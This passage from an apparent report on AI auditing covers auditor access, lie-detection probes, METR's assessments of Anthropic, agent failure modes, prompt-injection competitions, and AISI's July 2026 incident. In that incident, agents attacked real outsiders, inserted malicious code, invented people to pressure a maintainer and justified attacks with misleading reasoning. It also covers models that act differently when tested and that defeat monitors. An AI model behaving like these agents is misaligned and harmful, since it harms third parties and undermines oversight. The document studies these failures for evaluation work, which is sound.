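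A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, tentatively reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when one added sentence told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. But that sentence also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the two results may be compatible.

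Since the effect can raise or lower the score, evaluators can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes narrowing the claim instead when evaluators know a model behaves differently in tests and in use. "The agent refused every fraudulent refund in our test environment" is a weaker claim than "the agent refuses fraudulent refunds", but the evaluator can defend it.

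### What the reports leave out

Many reports omit the details a reader needs to check for these problems. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside organisations published on leading AI systems between 2023 and 2025. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine elements, such as the test method, its limitations and the evaluators' identity. The average score was 0.86.

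The 20 reports usually described what the evaluators tested and how, but often left out the circumstances of the evaluation. Only seven stated what access and resources the evaluators had, and only three covered how the developer chose them, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those three mostly gave such details for the people whose scores served as a human baseline, not for the evaluators. None of the reports specified what changes to the system would make its findings out of date.

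Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators did their work, so a careful evaluation would score low if its report disclosed little. They propose that each report include an "audit card" with the missing information. They acknowledge that filling it in would add work for evaluators who are often already short of time.

Reed and colleagues took three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their sections on chemical and biological risks with STREAM, a checklist of what such reports should contain. Of the 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included an example question, a full description of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would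 have led the company to a different conclusion. Without the last of these, a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed the company's conclusion.

A report can omit the most important part of a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

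These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse. But three reports are a small sample, and STREAM covers only sets of test questions in one field and has no criteria for red-teaming. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over the years.

Reporting on social harms, by contrast, seems to have become less detailed. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reviewed 186 reports that developers published with a model's release and 183 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. They scored the level of detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting averaged 0.72 and outsiders' 2.62. Meta published detailed bias results for its first two Llama models but only vague remarks for Llama 4.

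The difference between 0.72 and 2.62 partly reflects how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They found outside evaluations by searching for these topics, so an outsider who ignored bias would not be counted under bias, while a developer who ignored it scored zero. The figures are therefore better evidence that developers leave topics out than that they test them badly. Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows, for instance, how many people it paid to label data and where they lived. One interviewee at a developer said companies run these evaluations if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

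Some newer reports are more open. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions METR could use and states that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods and the checks for distortions. Reporting these would fix many of the omissions that Reed and colleagues found. But the list doesn't include who selected and paid the evaluators, which Staufer and colleagues found to be among the details that reports were least likely to disclose.

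### What a found failure establishes

A documented failure shows that a system can fail in that way, even if the tests weren't a representative sample. AISI's universal jailbreak showed that someone could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards as OpenAI had configured them for the test, however many other attacks those safeguards had stopped. If a company claims that its agent never pays on a forged receipt, one transcript of it doing so refutes the claim.

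The evaluator still has to confirm that the failure is real. The runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating looked like false alarms when peralice first skimmed them, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. The evaluator also has to state which system failed, since customers may never have access to a version with its safeguards switched off.

One failure is also weak evidence of how often the system fails. If the refund agent fails once in 300 representative conversations, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,000 to one in 70. The retailer would need many more trials to narrow that range, but it can start looking for the cause without them. It can also keep the forged receipt and repeat the test after every update. If the agent pays again, the fault is still there or has come back.

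## How much access do auditors get, and what difference does it make?

A tester can show that the refund agent pays on a forged receipt just by sending it one. But only the retailer or the model's developer can provide the material the tester needs to find out why the agent paid, how often it has done so before, or whether the retailer already knew.

### Kinds of access

| What the auditor can see | What it might reveal about the refund agent |
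|---|---|
| Outputs: the agent's replies and actions | It refunds a forged receipt |
| Probabilities: how likely the model rated each possible next word | It came close to refusing |
| Internals: the model's activations and weights | Signs that it detected the forgery before it paid |
| Training data | Thousands of examples in which approval was the right answer |
| Documents: internal tests, risk assessments, approvals | A test before launch found the same fault |
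| Staff | An engineer opened the unlimited account to clear a backlog |
| Logs of live use | It has paid on 40 forged receipts since March |

Auditors also need time, a high enough query limit and enough computing power to analyse the results. They can get very little time. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigators were three researchers who had six days.

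An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. METR has evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. The developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can study the internals, but an outsider still can't interview the staff or read the internal test results. Conversely, an auditor who reads a company's confidential risk report may never get access to the model itself.

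Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and see outputs. An auditor who can look inside a model should do better than one who can't, but companies resist giving that access, so it matters how much it helps and in which audits.

### An experiment with access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each of the three resources adds to an audit and whether one can replace another. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer an audit question from whatever information it is given.

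At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's output. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind that output. Further levels added the neural network's hidden layers, which process the data between input and output, one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times, with different random data and starting points.

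They then drew curves through the combinations of access and queries that gave equally good audits. If the same curve passes through "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
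| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Amount of data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | Up to 1,400 queries for each model | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as applicants to accept or reject. If it accepts 60 per cent of male applicants and 50 per cent of female applicants, its fairness gap is 0.10. With all but the smallest probes, extra queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

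This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The auditor's main problem is sampling error. Take an auditor who tests 50 men and 50 women on a classifier that accepts about half of each. The standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10.

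That is as large as the gap in the example, but it falls to 0.01 with 5,000 men and 5,000 women. New York's bias auditors therefore had little need for the hiring tools' weights and would have gained more from larger, more complete records of real applicants.

### Catching a developer who swaps answers

The result was very different when the simulated developer cheated. For example, if an auditor submitted an applicant whom the model would reject, the developer might report the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it accepts. Goyal and colleagues made each swap hard to spot by choosing the most similar applicant who got the opposite answer with a score of about the same strength.

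They measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With access to only the prediction, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. "Accept" is a plausible answer for almost anyone, so it doesn't reveal whose application produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details of the applicant that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

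Black-box access was insufficient for this audit. But the simulated developer used a fairly simple deception. It passed on the real internals of the wrong application, and the probe could be trained to detect that they did not match the applicant. A developer that fabricated matching internals would be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers is harder than flipping an answer, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fabrication.

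### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are sizes in billions of parameters). The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the transcripts used to train the probe, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

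| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave a slightly better AUROC than 3,000 transcripts without that layer, so an auditor would do better to ask for the layer than for thirty times as much text. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC, so a company could withhold most of the model's internals without weakening this audit much.

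The averages combine very different results for individual models. The probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral when it used the reply text alone. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing hidden layers. If a rule set the level of access based on tests of Gemma, Mistral's auditors could get too little.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest replies. If 1 per cent of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. An auditor could still use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but could not treat a flag as proof of a lie.

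Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data. In one, the model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and in a third, it described itself in the opposite way from usual. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies used in training to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

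Adding data beyond about 560 transcripts tended to lower performance on unfamiliar lies, and access to hidden layers lowered performance on the changed answers. The probes had probably learned features specific to their training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. This seriously limits auditors, who rarely know in advance how a system might deceive them. If the refund agent misreports its actions to hide a mistake, it will do so without being told to lie, so a probe that relies on traces of that instruction might miss it.

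### How far the results carry over

Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on artificial data, using only five numbers as input and a correct answer for every example. A real auditor has no collection of the retailer's transcripts with every lie already labelled. The charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes performance look better than an auditor could expect from one attempt. However, a method other than a probe might do better with the same resources, so low scores do not prove that the task is impossible.

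The study is a better guide to which resources matter for a given audit question than to how much of each a real audit needs. It also did not test access to the training data, the weights themselves, documents or staff.

An earlier experiment gives some evidence that access to the weights and training data helps auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, investigators with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team with only API access did not. That team could only send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

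The game supports Casper and colleagues' position, but few teams took part. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game alone can't show how much each helped. If the training data was enough to reveal the objective, an auditor might not need the weights.

Newer work suggests a smaller benefit from access to a model's internals alone. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that white-box deception detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones. *Liars' Bench* found that existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. Auditors would most want help from the internals in those cases.

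### What access has added in practice

Real assessments have no control group, so it is hard to measure what access contributed, but assessors can report which evidence changed their minds. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of non-public information that strengthened its conclusions about OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

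Working inside a company lets an assessor test systems that never reach customers and can't be tested through an API alone. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

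A request for records can also lead the company to examine them more closely. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might have done so later, or not at all, without an outside request for the transcripts.

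### Three assessments of one company

METR assessed Anthropic's models or risk reports several times in the autumn of 2026, with very different access:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of API use | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
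| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information |

METR (2026) ran a few of its own tests on Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's written reasoning. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models, and it called the assessment preliminary.

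The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026), was lighter still, relying solely on the internal report. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument or conclusions that go beyond its evidence, but they can't tell whether the company left out an unfavorable test result. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

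From 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They spent about 140 working days on one question about one company. By comparison, an initial ISO 42001 audit of an AI producer with 150 people in AI-related work takes an estimated 13 auditor days. The data for METR's assessment included training measurements, the amount of computing power Anthropic used, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's report, as quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

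METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### What the extra access revealed

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

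The public wording was defensible because the private estimate was below two and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. Still, the public report would have given readers a different impression, and an auditor who saw only that report could not have detected the difference.

The difference affected METR's verdict. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

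### Vetoes and redactions

Readers of the November assessment could check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing, though it acknowledges that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

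The published case for a speed-up rests largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptical reader could conclude from these figures that the speed-up was small. METR had further evidence against that conclusion but could not show it.

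Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden material. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

How much a company redacted is a poor basis for ranking assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues' review had no redactions partly because they had seen so little. Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction, either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside those companies. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models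 is probably more useful to rivals than most evidence about how its agents might misbehave.

A company's right to veto an audit report is worse for readers than a right to redact it. If the auditor can disclose that a report was redacted, readers at least know something is missing, whereas a vetoed report may leave no trace. The published reports may then be more favourable than the full set. There is no sign that Anthropic ever vetoed a METR review, but a reader who sees ten mild reviews can't tell whether a harsher one was blocked. Reviewers may also soften their wording in advance to avoid a veto.

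### Embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, so a published report may omit some of the evidence.

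Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and to be independent of the company they assess. It says they should not hold equity in that company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

Embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow how the company decides to build and release them, and speak directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Outside testers usually receive a nearly finished model, but an embedded evaluator might learn that an earlier version had failed a safety test, and that further training had removed the visible symptom without anyone knowing whether it had removed the cause.

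Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR's access depends on its agreement with Anthropic, and an evaluator at another company may get worse terms. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives platform auditors a legal right of access to all relevant data and premises. But deep access doesn't guarantee a good audit, as the largely paper-based platform audits showed. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are particularly useful because other researchers can rerun them even when they can't examine redacted evidence.

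### Secrecy, privacy and security

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that, even through an ordinary API, outsiders can work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train another model to imitate it. The training data and logs may contain personal information, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

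A company that gives confidential files to several auditors has to worry about the security of each one, because attackers target auditors too. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards (*Update on Security at METR*, 2026).

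Working on site removes much of this risk, because the auditor can study the material on the company's equipment without taking copies away. But it doesn't help the public check the auditor's conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers." If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping that information secret serves the public, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't judge which purpose a redaction serves without seeing the redacted text.

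One solution is to show the full report in confidence to someone such as a regulator, who could confirm that the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A second assessor with the same access could also check the first one's interpretation, which would be useful when the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

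Auditors can also ask for less access when that is enough to answer their question. If they only need to estimate a fairness gap, a company could keep its weights private and allow many more queries. An auditor trying to catch swapped answers would have good reason to insist on access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. They also cite methods for auditing a model without revealing the model or its data. These methods work best for questions the auditor can specify in advance, so they are less useful to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

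An auditor of the refund agent would probably learn more from its live permissions and the refund log than from the model's weights. The log contains customers' names and bank details, which the retailer could replace with codes while keeping the dates, amounts and approvals.

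## Do audits detect the failures of AI agents?

An auditor can usually judge a chatbot one answer at a time. An agent takes many actions in a row, often on systems that other people own or change, so a harmful outcome may not be visible in any single action. There is little evidence that audits catch such outcomes, and most of it comes from attacking agents in tests and reading their transcripts, not from certificates or legal assessments.

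### Five ways an agent can cause harm

A series of harmless steps can produce a harmful result. Suppose a thief contacts the retailer's refund agent posing as a customer. The agent changes the email address on the customer's account to the thief's, looks up an old gift card and resends its code to the new address. The thief now has the gift card, but a reviewer who checked the three actions one by one would find nothing wrong, because the retailer allows each of them.

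An agent's permissions determine how much harm a mistake can cause. A model that accepts a forged receipt behaves the same way whether the agent's account has a £200 limit or no limit, but the possible loss is larger without one.

Instructions can also reach an agent through the data it reads, which is known as indirect prompt injection. The refund agent has to read receipts and emails, and the model may treat text inside them as a command. A forged receipt could contain an instruction to approve the refund.

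An agent can act on another agent's error. A courier company's agent might report a delayed parcel as lost, and a retailer's agent might then issue a refund because it relies on the courier's report. Each company could test its own agent thoroughly without finding the fault.

A tool can also change without the retailer noticing. If an outside fraud-checking service starts returning a blank result when it is busy, the refund agent may treat the blank as a pass. The retailer has not changed the model or its own settings, so it has no obvious reason to test the agent again.

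Testers can't try every sequence of tool calls. An agent that calls one of ten tools at each of six steps has a million possible sequences, before counting the customers and documents it might encounter.

The table gives a judgement on whether each practice would detect each failure. E marks a judgement based on observed cases, and R marks one based only on reasoning from what the practice involves.

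| Failure | ISO 42001 certification | EU conformity assessment | Bias audit | Red-teaming | Log review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of harmless steps | Unlikely (R) | Possible for high-risk systems (R) | No (R) | Yes, if the test runs are long enough (E) | Yes, afterwards (E) |
| Excessive permissions | Possible, if auditors look at live settings (R) | Possible, at the design stage (R) | No (R) | Only if the test copies the live permissions (R) | Yes, once the agent uses them (E) |
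| Instructions hidden in data | Unlikely (R) | Possible for high-risk systems (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Only if the log keeps what the agent read (R) |
| Other agents | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) | No (R) | Only if the agents run together (R) | Yes, afterwards (E) |
| Changed tool | Possible, up to a year later (R) | Only if the change triggers a new assessment (R) | Only if it alters selection rates (R) | Only if testers repeat the test (R) | Only if the log keeps tool results (R) |

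Only five of the 25 judgements rest on evidence, and all five concern red-teaming or log review. The other practices may detect more failures than the table suggests. For example, no provider has yet had to complete an EU conformity assessment, so nobody can know how many agentic failures these assessments would find. Certification can also help indirectly, because a company that keeps good records gives a log reviewer more to examine.

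### Checking the parts but not the connections

Aircraft makers have long known that sound parts can combine into an unsafe machine, but they still sometimes fail to prevent it. Davis and colleagues point to the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Updated control software had gone into service without adequate review of how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

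The 58 documents in their review of AI audits cover connections between the components of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between AI systems. In the retailer's case, these connections would include the link between the model and the payment software, the way staff handle the agent's requests for approval, and exchanges with the courier's agent.

Few of the audits assessed the connections. Forty of the 58 documents covered technical performance, usually the model's. Only six covered compatibility (whether connected parts work together), and only four covered oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions). Where two AI systems were involved, auditors often assessed the supplier's model and the customer's product separately. Separate assessments would miss the courier problem because each agent could pass its own.

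The review is less informative about today's agents than about older systems. Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024, left out ISO standards, and found that general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems made up only 29 per cent of the sample. But the division between suppliers and customers remains, because most agents on sale run on another company's model. The seller can't inspect the model, and the model's developer can't see how customers use the agent.

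### What companies disclose about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025, for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

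Even published results are often about the model rather than the agent. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a developer's report on what a system can do and what risks it poses, while 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 42001. The companies that sell agents to businesses mostly treated safety as compliance and data security, so a customer who asks one of them for evidence of safety is likely to receive a compliance certificate.

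HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, is typical. It had several compliance certifications, and an outside firm had tried to break into it, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results. Breeze requires human approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and run without approval, so the safety of those agents depends on settings that HubSpot doesn't choose.

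The Index also raises concerns about log review. Ten agents showed users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, while twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Developers may keep better logs internally, but a customer's auditor may not get them.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company may test its agent without telling anyone. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of them made substantive comments. The figures are from the latest edition, but they are almost a year old and this market changes quickly.

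### What attack competitions have found

Outsiders can test an agent without waiting for its developer to publish anything. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which red-teamers attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. The sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI and its American counterpart coordinated the judging, using detailed criteria for a successful attack.

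In a newer competition, held in March and April 2026, entrants submitted software instead of typing attacks themselves. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 21 attacking harnesses and 20 defending ones, all running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest agents resist attack, but they show how much test results depend on the choice of test.

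The organisers ran their own basic attacker against their own basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios:

| Attacker's success rate | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Above 70% | 7 |
| 22% to 48% | 5 |
| Below 20%, with at least one success | 6 |
| No successes in 50 attempts | 3 |

An auditor who happened to test only the last three scenarios would have reported no failures, even though the same agent failed most of the time in seven others. Even in those three, the true success rate could be almost 6 per cent, according to the formula for tests without failures.

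Eleven of the 21 scenarios tested whether agents would follow instructions hidden in data, and six tested whether they would leak private data. These tests are useful for the refund agent, which handles both forged receipts and bank details. But every scenario had an attacker, so such a competition can't show what an agent might do to finish a difficult task when nobody is attacking it.

### AISI's test in July 2026

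AISI found out by accident whether an audit would detect the failures of AI agents. In July 2026, it gave agents the task of finding protected data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do.

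In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another finding was that one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. An auditor who read only the later agents' transcripts could not have fully explained what those agents did.

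Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI had not thought it necessary to tell them not to. In some runs, faulty instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then found the other cases through automated scanning and expert reading of the logs. This review worked, but it began only after the security alert. A score for finding the protected data would not have revealed the attack.

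AISI's test shows that an organisation with unusual expertise in testing agents could run one for days without noticing that it was attacking outsiders. The test can't measure how often an agent would behave like this in an ordinary office, and AISI cautions that members of the public can't use these models in the same configuration.

### What the replay showed

Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation without internet access.

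The researchers took the harness's summary of earlier work from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the agent continue. They also asked the model separately whether the attack would be harmful and whether it would be within the scope of its task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

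An auditor who interviewed the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion from its correct answers. Five of the other six models in the experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, including Mythos 5.

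Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. They recorded how far each of eight models went, from harmlessly looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
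| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same failure rate, but it means something different for each. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles to the attack, so it might attack if doing so were easier. A report that gave only the failure rate would not show this difference.

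Opus 5.5's result is also uncertain. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also stated much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they reliably act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers couldn't determine how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour rather than better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

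The replays also showed that log review can miss attacks. Depending on the model, remarks about possible harm appeared in the written reasoning in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which the model attacked. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have missed the rest.

Some of the reasoning was worse than none because it was falsely reassuring. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In a separate incident, Anthropic had found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning would have justified it. A reviewer is safer comparing the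 agent's actions with its permissions than relying on its explanation.

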